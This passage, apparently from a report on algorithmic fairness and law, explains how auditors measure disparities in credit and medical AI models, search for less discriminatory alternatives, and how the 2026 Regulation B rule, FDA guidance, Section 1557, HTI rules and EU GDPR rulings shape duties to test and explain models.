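A hospital that uses GPT-5.4 can't run this check because OpenAI doesn't release the model's full trace. But if staff suspect that a sentence in a patient's record has distorted the answer, they can run the question several times with and without that sentence and see whether the answer changes.

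## Disparities, proxies and less discriminatory models

An audit for discrimination can produce three findings that people often confuse: outcomes differ between groups, the model can infer which group someone belongs to, and the model uses that inference. A lender that scores people only on income will approve a smaller share of a poorer group without inferring anyone's group. A network may contain enough information to identify a patient's sex but not use it to detect a fracture. A model can also use group membership and show no gap in outcomes, if another input cancels the effect.

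### Measuring a disparity

In US lending, auditors usually start with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by a comparison group's. If a lender approves 48% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants, the ratio is 0.48/0.60, or 0.80. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of adverse impact. Lenders' auditors now use this threshold too, but a ratio above 0.80 does not itself protect a lender from liability under lending law.

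The ratio does not account for sample size. With 100 applicants in each group, chance could easily produce a 12-point gap, but with 10,000 in each it almost certainly could not. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 99% of one group and 97% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, but the lender refuses the second group three times as often.

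Approval rates also don't account for whether applicants would have repaid, unlike error rates. The invented figures below assume, unrealistically, that the auditor knows this for every applicant.

| Measure | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 (60%) | 480 (48%) |
| True positive rate: approved, among those who would repay | 560 of 800 (70%) | 448 of 700 (64%) |
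| False positive rate: approved, among those who would default | 40 of 200 (20%) | 32 of 300 (11%) |
| Positive predictive value: would repay, among those approved | 93.3% | 93.3% |

The lender can point out that approved borrowers repay equally often in both groups. A Black applicant who would have repaid can answer that the lender was less likely to approve them than a White applicant who would have repaid. Both are right, and no adjustment of the cut-offs will satisfy everyone. If p is the share of a group that would repay, the three measures (TPR, FPR and PPV for short) are tied together:

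FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

When repayment rates differ between groups and the predictive values are equal, the true and false positive rates can't both be equal unless the model approves no defaulters. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, in a study of scores that predict reoffending. An auditor therefore has to say which measure matters and why.

Lenders see repayment only on the loans they make, so in practice an auditor of a credit model can calculate the last row of the table but not the two above it. But hospitals often know the diagnosis of everyone they scan, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, could show that classifiers wrongly reported "no finding" more often for Black, Hispanic and female patients.

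### Estimating race when nobody recorded it

Mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race, but Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about it for other consumer credit. Auditors therefore estimate it, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

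Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70% are White, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. Multiplying 0.3 by 4 and 0.7 by 1 gives 1.2 and 0.7, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2/1.9, or 63%. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

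These probabilities can make a disparity look smaller than it is. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 applicants in one neighbourhood each have an 80% probability of being Black, and 1,000 in another each have a 20% probability. Every applicant is either Black or White. The lender approves 48% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants in both places, so the true ratio is 0.80. An auditor who weights each outcome by the applicant's probabilities gets approval rates of 51.8% and 56.2%, and a ratio of 0.92. Each neighbourhood's approval rate mixes the two groups, so the method credits some of each group's outcomes to the other.

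Assigning each person to their most likely group can instead exaggerate a disparity. Suppose the lender approves 48% of applicants in the first neighbourhood and 60% in the second, whatever their race. The true ratio of Black to White approval rates is 0.875, but an auditor who counts everyone in the first neighbourhood as Black and everyone in the second as White gets 0.80. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues (2019) worked out when each method overstates a disparity and when it understates one.

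A 2014 study by Charles River Associates for an auto-lending trade group tested BISG on mortgage borrowers whose race was on record. With a required probability of at least 80%, BISG correctly identified fewer than a quarter of the African American borrowers. The trade group had an interest in discrediting the method, which regulators were using against its members, but the result is plausible because a high threshold would miss people with common surnames in racially mixed areas. A lender that also makes mortgages can test BISG on its mortgage applicants before relying on it for credit cards.

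### What networks can tell about a patient's race

Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, although doctors can't see race in such images. None of the obvious explanations they tested was enough. Body mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave 0.61. Networks could still predict race from X-rays that had been filtered until a person would not recognise them as X-rays.

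The researchers had trained those networks to predict race, so the result shows that the images contain information about race, not that a pneumonia detector uses it. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) concluded that being able to predict race from a disease detector's internal layers doesn't establish that the detector uses race for its diagnoses. They also found that true and false positive rates differed between racial groups, but part of the difference disappeared when they resampled the test patients to correct for differences in the groups' make-up and rates of disease. Without that resampling, an auditor would have attributed to the network some differences that came from the mix of patients.

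*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, reports that disease classifiers that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The researchers could remove much of the gap on data like the training data, but the improvement often did not carry over to data from elsewhere. A vendor's fairness results may therefore not hold for a hospital's own patients. The correlation across models is weaker evidence that a classifier uses demographic information than the shortcut testing by Brown and colleagues, which deliberately varied how much a network encoded about age.

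Some of the information about race in chest x-rays may come from how staff take and process the images. William Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings affected networks' predictions of race. Calibrating a diagnostic model for those settings, without using patients' race, reduced its underdiagnosis of some groups. This is good evidence that at least part of the gap in underdiagnosis had a technical cause that a hospital could correct.

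### Why deleting an input doesn't settle the matter

Deleting a proxy from a credit model may not solve the problem, because many other inputs can each carry a little information about race, and a network can combine them. Suppose 20% of applicants are Black, and ten inputs each add 0.5 to the log-odds that a particular applicant is Black. If the inputs are independent within each group, together they raise the probability from 20% to 97%, and deleting one of them lowers it only to 96%.

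After retraining, the model may also put more weight on the remaining inputs, as may have happened when Cho and colleagues masked "tomorrow" in discharge notes. Removing an input can even widen the gap. A record of on-time rent may be strongly correlated with race and still help applicants whose credit files are otherwise thin, so removing it would hurt the group the lender meant to protect.

An auditor can estimate how much of an input's weight comes from its link to group membership. In a simple linear model, let y be default, x the input and g a variable that is 1 for members of the group:

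y = a + bx + cg

If the developer leaves out g, the weight on x becomes b + cδ, where δ measures how strongly x predicts g. Suppose x records attendance at a certain type of college. Graduates of these colleges default 2 percentage points more often than other applicants of the same race, so b is 0.02. Group members default 5 points more often than others with the same education, so c is 0.05. The group's share is 40 points higher among these graduates than among other applicants, so δ is 0.4. Without g, the model adds 4 points to a graduate's predicted default risk, and half of that is a penalty for probable race.

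Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed including g during training and then scoring everyone as if they had the same value of g. In this example, the penalty for the college would fall to the 2 points attributable to the college itself. The lender would need data on race and would have to explain to its lawyers why race was in the training data. The correction is harder to check in a neural network, where effects depend on combinations of inputs.

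A gap can also grow without any proxy. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the machine-learning models. It attributed the wider disparities mainly to the models' greater flexibility in fitting the relationship between finances and default, not to their ability to reconstruct race. An audit that looked only for proxies in such a model would therefore miss most of what widened the gap.

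### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A less discriminatory alternative is a model that serves the same business purpose with a smaller disparity between groups. Equally accurate models can rely on different inputs and so refuse different people. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) measured such differences in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, using data on people whom US courts had scored for their risk of reoffending. One model was only 1% less accurate than the best model but gave a different prediction for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model within that 1% margin was chosen.

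If model choice changes the outcome for so many people, some choices may refuse fewer members of a disadvantaged group. An auditor can set this up as a search:

minimise disparity(f), subject to loss(f) ≤ loss(f₀) + ε

Here f₀ is the lender's current model, loss measures prediction errors, and ε is the largest increase in errors the lender should have to accept. The auditor can generate candidates by varying the inputs, the settings and the random starting point, or by adding a penalty for disparity during training. The candidates don't need race as an input, but the auditor uses recorded or estimated race to compare them and to calculate any disparity penalty during training.

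Changing the model is different from giving each group its own cut-off, which would treat applicants differently because of their race. Separate cut-offs can also reduce profit. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) compared cut-offs using 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, cut-offs that equalised true positive rates kept 92.8%, and those that equalised approval rates kept 69.8%. The paper held the scores fixed, so these figures show the profit lost by correcting a given score, not what a better search for models might achieve.

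The label, meaning the outcome a model is trained to predict, can matter more than any setting, as Obermeyer and colleagues found when they replaced cost with chronic conditions. Blattner and Spiess compared ways to reduce disparities in credit models. Dropping the inputs most closely linked to the disparity did little for fairness and reduced accuracy, whereas automated searches produced a range of models with better trade-offs between the two.

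When an auditor searches many models for the one with the smallest approval gap, the selected model may look better than it is partly by chance. If the auditor measures approval gaps on 2,000 people from each group, the standard error of a gap is about 1.6 percentage points. Among 100 models with the same true gap and independent errors, the best would look about 4 points better than it is. Models tested on the same people have related errors, so the real effect is smaller, but the auditor should still measure the selected model again on people not used in the search.

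Failing to find a less discriminatory model does not prove that none exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method for linear classifiers that either returns a less discriminatory model or certifies that no linear model meets the stated limits on the given dataset. The certificate doesn't cover neural networks, other inputs or future applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that no purely quantitative definition is adequate and that the legal test has to include whether the search was reasonable. A lender's best defence is therefore a record of what it tried, how much accuracy each candidate model lost, and why it stopped searching.

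### Where Upstart and its monitor disagreed

Upstart, an online lending platform, evaluates borrowers with a machine learning model that uses their education as well as their credit history. In 2019, the CFPB reported that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower. The next year, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, obtained quotes for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in their college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University.

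Both results can be true, because a model can treat most people better than an old scorecard and still penalise graduates of one college. Neither result shows whether Upstart could have used a less discriminatory model, because neither test included a search for one.

Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund then appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, and it published four reports between 2021 and 2024. The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants and identified an alternative model that reduced the gap. The alternative was slightly less accurate, and the monitor and Upstart could not agree on whether it served Upstart's business needs well enough. The monitor favoured treating models as comparable if their difference in accuracy was within the range of statistical uncertainty. Upstart did not accept that approach, and the monitorship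 ended with the dispute unresolved.

Deciding how to calculate the uncertainty is difficult. Suppose the current model has an AUROC of 0.750, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.742 to 0.758, and the alternative has an AUROC of 0.745, which is inside that interval. But because both models scored the same borrowers, an auditor can estimate the difference between them much more precisely, perhaps as 0.003 to 0.007. On that evidence, the alternative is almost certainly less accurate. A company might also worry about accepting such a loss at every update, since ten losses of 0.005 would add up to 0.05.

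That doesn't show that Upstart was right to reject the alternative. A drop can be statistically certain but too small to matter commercially, and neither interval measures its cost in dollars. The lender and the auditor could settle this by agreeing on the largest acceptable loss, measured in expected defaults or profit, before the search begins. Otherwise, the lender can reject any alternative that is even slightly worse, and the search will almost never succeed.

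### The 2026 change to Regulation B

For nearly 50 years, such a search had a clear purpose under Regulation B. Its commentary described an "effects test", which applied even if the lender meant no harm. A practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that less discriminatory means could not reasonably meet as well. Lawyers call this disparate impact, while disparate treatment is intentional.

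The CFPB removed the effects test in a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July. Under the new commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Act does not prohibit neutral practices, except for neutral criteria that function as proxies for protected characteristics and are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of those characteristics.

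An auditor can show that an input functions as a proxy, but a network has no intentions, so any intent must be found in the people who built or used it. The word "applied" means that buying a model from a vendor is not a complete defence. If a lender learns that an input stands in for race and keeps it for that reason, the exception covers it. It is less clear whether the exception covers a lender that keeps the input because it predicts repayment, knowing that it hurts Black applicants. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a 1979 constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of a harmful effect, not merely in spite of it. If courts read the new commentary the same way, continuing to use an input after an audit identifies it as a proxy would not by itself be unlawful.

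#### The CFPB's reasons

The CFPB argues mainly from the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The CFPB finds no such wording in the credit statute, and notes that regulators originally based the effects test only on congressional committee reports.

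The agency also worries that lenders will consider race to avoid disparities, which it says raises constitutional concerns, and that they will avoid policies that could expand credit. Commenters argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that proxies and pretexts for discrimination remain unlawful, and that disparate-impact liability may burden AI developers and hold back models that could widen access to credit. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026) defends the rule as a return to the statute's text and to rigorous evidence.

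#### The critics' case

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments came from individuals, and a majority opposed the change. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), by the consumer group NCLC, points out that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. A 1976 Senate report told courts to look to *Griggs* when applying the credit law. Other opponents noted that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination.

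The most awkward precedent for the CFPB is *Inclusive Communities* (2015). The Supreme Court said there that a part of the Fair Housing Act covering mortgage lending allows disparate-impact claims, although, like the credit law, it has no wording about effects. The CFPB answers that a nearby exemption for property appraisers makes sense only if such claims exist, and that the credit law has no equivalent exemption. This distinction is reasonable, but it infers a lot from one exemption.

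Lower courts have given the question little attention. According to the CFPB, two federal appeals courts found that the credit law allows these claims but did not analyse its text, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of the decisions on other grounds. Two more courts assumed that the law allows the claims without deciding whether it does. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the new rule may not decide the matter. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether judges will agree with the CFPB.

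#### What the rule leaves open for auditors

Some lenders supported the rule but asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race, using methods such as BISG, to check for discrimination. The CFPB declined, so the rule neither adds a ban on these methods nor explicitly permits them. The CFPB said that an answer would need too much detail for a regulation and that it had no authority over other laws that still use an effects test. It also left it to the courts to decide whether a statistical disparity alone can prove intent.

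### The lawsuits

In late May 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three others sued in federal court in Washington, DC, to overturn the rule. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). BLDS does statistical analysis for clients that include banks, and SolasAI develops software. Both have a commercial interest in lenders testing for disparities.

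The plaintiffs argue that the rule conflicts with the statute and that the CFPB skipped required steps, including an analysis of the effect on small businesses. To have standing to sue, they first have to show that the rule harmed them. The Alliance says its work on reducing the risk of disparate impact will disappear as lenders lose interest. Mayer Brown (2026) says standing could be an obstacle, because in 2018 a court dismissed the Alliance's earlier case against federal housing regulators for lack of it.

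The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the judge ordered filings on the main legal questions for 29 September and 10 November, with a further deadline in December. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second challenge in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October. NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent the two groups, so NCLC's commentary on the rule is also an advocate's.

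### What remains under housing and state law

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, home equity loans and other credit for buying or improving a home, but it doesn't cover ordinary credit cards or car loans. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation, but it can't undo the Supreme Court decision that allows these claims. Federal enforcement is shrinking, so most new cases will probably come from private plaintiffs and states. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has stopped bringing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

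In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over its use of an AI model. The state alleged that the model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate of former students at each applicant's college. It also alleged that Earnest failed to test its models for disparate impact, automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and sent inaccurate denial notices. Earnest agreed to test its models, adopt written policies on AI and report to the state. No court ruled on the allegations, so the settlement isn't a precedent, but it suggests to other lenders what a state may ask them to produce.

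Other states are moving in the same direction. In the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, 14 attorneys general maintain that disparate-impact law remains enforceable and that federal agencies can't rewrite it. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. California's legislature passed a bill to increase enforcement in lending and housing (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). But the Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents lenders, sued to block New Jersey's rules, which its lawyers called the most aggressive in the country (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

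### Which findings matter under each test

A national lender may face an intent test for a car loan under the revised Regulation B and an effects test for the same loan under state law. The same audit can be used for both tests, but its findings count differently under each.

| Finding | Under an effects test | Under an intent test |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes differ between groups | Starts the case | Circumstantial, and probably weak alone |
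| The model can infer group membership | Not required | Shows only that a proxy is possible |
| The model uses that inference | Helps identify the cause and may undercut the business justification | Shows that an input functions as a proxy, but not why anyone chose it |
| A less discriminatory model exists | Can decide the case | Suspicious if the lender knew of it and had no business reason to reject it |
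| Records of why staff chose an input | Help to show a business need | Often the most important evidence |

To assess a claim of intentional discrimination, an auditor needs documents more than queries to the model. Useful records include notes on the choice of inputs, the alternatives the developers tested, the disparity figures they saw, and the dates of each. If the developers added a college's default rate after seeing that it improved predictions within every racial group, that supports an innocent explanation. Adding the same input with the same weight after a manager complained about the number of approvals in Black neighbourhoods would suggest an intent to discriminate.

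A rejected applicant might use a lender's search for a less discriminatory model as evidence that the lender chose its model because of race, which is the kind of balancing the CFPB warns about. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 employment case, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out a promotion exam after seeing the results by race, but said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they give it. By analogy, a lender takes less legal risk if it compares candidate models before launch and then applies one model to everybody than if it changes decisions after seeing who was refused.

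Some lenders may decide it is safer not to test for disparities. Congress tried to encourage self-testing in 1996 by letting lenders keep certain results confidential, but Regulation B limits this protection to tests that create new information, such as sending in people who pose as applicants. It doesn't cover statistics calculated from a lender's existing loan files, so it excludes most of the disparity measures an auditor of a credit model would use.

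## Explanation duties in medical and European law

A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons. None of the four sets of federal health rules below gives patients a similar right when a model influences their care. Under these rules, information goes to regulators, hospitals and clinicians, and most of it describes how the model behaves in general. In the EU, people can sometimes demand an explanation of an individual decision, depending on how automated the decision was and what kind of system produced the output.

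| Rules | Who receives the information | Evidence that would meet the duty | Account of an individual output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: FDA device review | The FDA, and users through the labelling | Accuracy tests, overall and by subgroup | No |
| US: exemption for decision support | Clinicians | Enough about inputs, development and testing to review a recommendation | Partly |
| US: Section 1557 (discrimination in healthcare) | Nobody automatically | A list of tools, results by group, records of corrections | No |
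| US: health software certification | Users of the software | Inputs, training data and test results | No |
| EU: GDPR (data protection) | The person affected | A record of the data and process used, and counterfactual tests | Yes, if the decision was automated |
| EU: AI Act, credit scoring | Regulators, lenders and, on request, applicants | Technical documents, logs and the decision record | Yes |
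| EU: AI Act, medical devices | Regulators, certifiers and hospitals | Technical documents, logs and instructions for use | Usually not |

### What the FDA asks of medical devices

Before most AI devices reach the US market, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence that they are safe and effective, often by comparison with a device already on sale. A manufacturer can pass this review without explaining any individual output.

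The FDA's fullest advice on AI devices is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a nonbinding draft from January 2025. It covers transparency, performance testing and monitoring after sale, and includes an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* lists the measures the agency mentions, including AUROC, sensitivity, specificity, predictive values, repeatability and results for subgroups of patients.

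Subgroup results are less reliable when they are based on few cases. Suppose a fracture detector finds 180 of 200 fractures in a test, including 18 of the 20 in patients over 85. Its measured sensitivity is 90% both overall and in patients over 85, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 94% for all patients and from 68% to 99% for the older group. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully report equal sensitivity in the test even if the device misses almost a third of fractures in patients over 85.

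The FDA has not committed to a date for the final version. Its device chief said the agency still planned to issue it, according to MedTech Dive, but the FDA's guidance agenda lists it on the "B-list", below the agency's top priorities.

The rules on later changes are more settled. A manufacturer that changes an approved high-risk device generally has to file a supplement to its application, unless a predetermined change control plan covers the change. The FDA reviews this plan in advance, and it describes the planned changes and how the manufacturer will test them. The plan must include performance requirements, and the device must stay safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the manufacturer needs no new application for each change the plan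 covers. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025.

The version a hospital runs may therefore differ from the version the FDA examined. If the plan tests only accuracy, a retrained classifier could start to rely on a different feature and still pass. To detect this, a hospital would have to repeat tests such as the marker swap on each new version.

### When a clinician's review keeps software outside device law

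Some clinical software never goes through FDA review. In 2016, Congress excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets all four of these conditions, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) set out:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic equipment.
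2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Because of the first condition, scan classifiers remain devices however good their explanations are. The fourth condition matters most for risk scores computed from health records and for language models that read clinical notes.

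The FDA reissued its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The commissioner presented the January revisions as a way to promote AI innovation. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the text did not specifically mention AI and that the agency had not asked for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

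According to Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth condition, the software or its labelling state in plain language the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and how the developers built and validated the algorithm. A clinician could know all of this and still not know why one patient scored 70 and the next scored 30. The clinician can redo the sum for a ten-item scorecard, but when a neural network combines 40 inputs, the general description doesn't let anyone check an individual recommendation, so the developer would probably want to add a list of the inputs that mattered for that patient.

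If that list is wrong, it would mislead the clinician and support the developer's claim that the product needs no FDA review. An auditor can test the list in the same way as a lender's reasons for denial, by changing the named inputs and checking whether the score changes. The auditor can also time clinicians or ask them to find planted errors, because the condition concerns whether they can review the basis for the output in practice.

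The time available for this review also matters. The FDA used to treat software for time-critical decisions as failing the third condition. According to National Law Review, the 2026 guidance drops most of that language and makes urgency and the level of automation part of the fourth condition. If a sepsis alert requires a response within minutes, it would be hard to argue that a nurse can review it independently, even with a faithful explanation.

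### Discrimination through decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services published a rule applying this ban to clinical algorithms (Federal Register, 2024). The relevant provision, § 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools", which can include a neural network, a spreadsheet or a paper flowchart that staff use in clinical decisions. The provision applies to hospitals, other providers and insurers that receive federal funds.

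A hospital has two continuing duties in addition to the ban. It must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure a protected characteristic, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. These duties took effect on 1 May 2025.

The word "measure" leaves a gap, because a tool can discriminate without using race as an input. The cost-prediction score that Obermeyer and colleagues audited did not use race, so a hospital searching its tools for race inputs would have missed it. The ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would learn of the problem only by comparing the health of Black and White patients with equal scores. The search will also return a long list of tools with little indication of which ones are harmful, because nearly every clinical model uses age or sex, usually for good medical reasons.

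The most useful evidence is therefore a list of the tools in use, error rates or health outcomes by group for the tools that influence important decisions, and a record of what the hospital changed. An attribution that ranks race or age low would add little, since other inputs can carry the same information. The rule doesn't require the hospital to tell patients about any of this or to explain a patient's score.

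A federal court has since struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concern gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include § 92.210.

### What certified health software must disclose

A hospital can't search for inputs that measure race or age unless it knows what the inputs are. Since the end of 2024, HTI-1, a rule from the federal office that coordinates health technology (ONC, 2024), has required developers of certified health record software to supply much of this information. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals that don't use certified software can lose some of their Medicare payments.

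The developer has to provide a set of facts, called source attributes, for each predictive tool that it supplies with the software. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists several of them:

- who developed and funded the tool
- its output, its intended use and uses that are out of scope
- whether it uses particular demographic data, social circumstances or assessments of health status
- a description of the training and test data

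Users must be able to open a plain-language version of the source attributes from within the software. These disclosures could have helped hospitals notice some of the faults described in earlier sections. A hospital that saw "antibiotic orders" among a sepsis model's inputs, or "total cost" as the output of a score meant to find sick patients, would have had a reason to investigate before installing it. But the source attributes describe the tool as a whole, so a clinician can't use them to find out why a particular patient triggered an alert. They also come from the developer. And a description of the training data doesn't show which inputs the finished model relies on.

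The same office, now called ASTP/ONC, has proposed to drop the requirement. Its proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, and one of the revisions would remove the "model card" requirements. According to ASTP/ONC, it published the proposal on 29 December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office argues that the model cards have no demonstrated clinical usefulness and that removing them fits the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

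The first argument may be right about busy clinicians, who have little reason to open a model card during a shift, but it is weaker for the committees that choose and monitor tools. The requirement covers models from record-system suppliers, which many hospitals use. If a final rule removes the requirement, Section 1557 will still require hospitals to look for sensitive inputs, but they will have to obtain the list of inputs through their contracts.

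### The GDPR and automated credit scores

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two judgments of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, determine what this means for credit.

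#### Who owes the explanation

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to meet their obligations. After a lender refused someone a loan because of information from SCHUFA, the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but it withheld the weights and argued that the lender had made the decision.

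The Court disagreed in December 2023, holding that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. If the score didn't count as a decision, the duty to explain would fall only on the lender, even though only the agency could give the explanation.

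A lender's decision logs can help show whether it "draws strongly" on a score, although the phrase sets no numerical threshold. If the lender received 1,000 applications with scores below its usual threshold and approved four, the score effectively decided those cases. If it approved 300 after a loan officer had looked at other documents, the agency could argue much more convincingly that the lender made its own decisions. An auditor who examined only the agency's model could not distinguish these situations.

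#### What the explanation has to contain

In the next case, an Austrian phone company refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a mobile contract for €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet answered that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied showed that CK had very good credit standing, although its assessment had found that CK couldn't be relied on to make the monthly payments.

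An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain more, and a second court had to decide what that meant in practice. The second court's expert recommended that CK receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check these, the company would also provide a list of scores computed by the same rule in the six months before and after.

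In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both the decision-making mechanism and its result. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", however complex, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. A formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't meet this standard, because most people couldn't understand it or use it to challenge the decision.

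The Court suggested that the Austrian court could instead accept an explanation that tells the person the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The Court didn't make it compulsory or say how many counterfactuals a company has to give.

The words "actually applied" matter most to an auditor because they require the explanation to be faithful. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation indicated good credit, but its actual assessment indicated poor credit. The Court held that the company had to explain this difference. An auditor could find such a mismatch by computing the score from the published explanation and comparing it with the logged score. If the company gives counterfactuals, it must generate them by rerunning the model that made the decision, not derive them from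 an attribution.

#### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied access when disclosure would reveal a business or trade secret, but the Court ruled out such blanket exclusions. If a company believes that part of the information is secret or contains other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

This allows two levels of evidence. The applicant gets a short explanation in plain language. The authority or court can get the formula, the logs and other people's scores, and can appoint an expert to test whether the short explanation is true. The Court did not give CK a direct right to the expert's whole list, so an applicant who suspects that an explanation is false may need an official to check it. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) notes that the Austrian court still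 had to decide the dispute itself.

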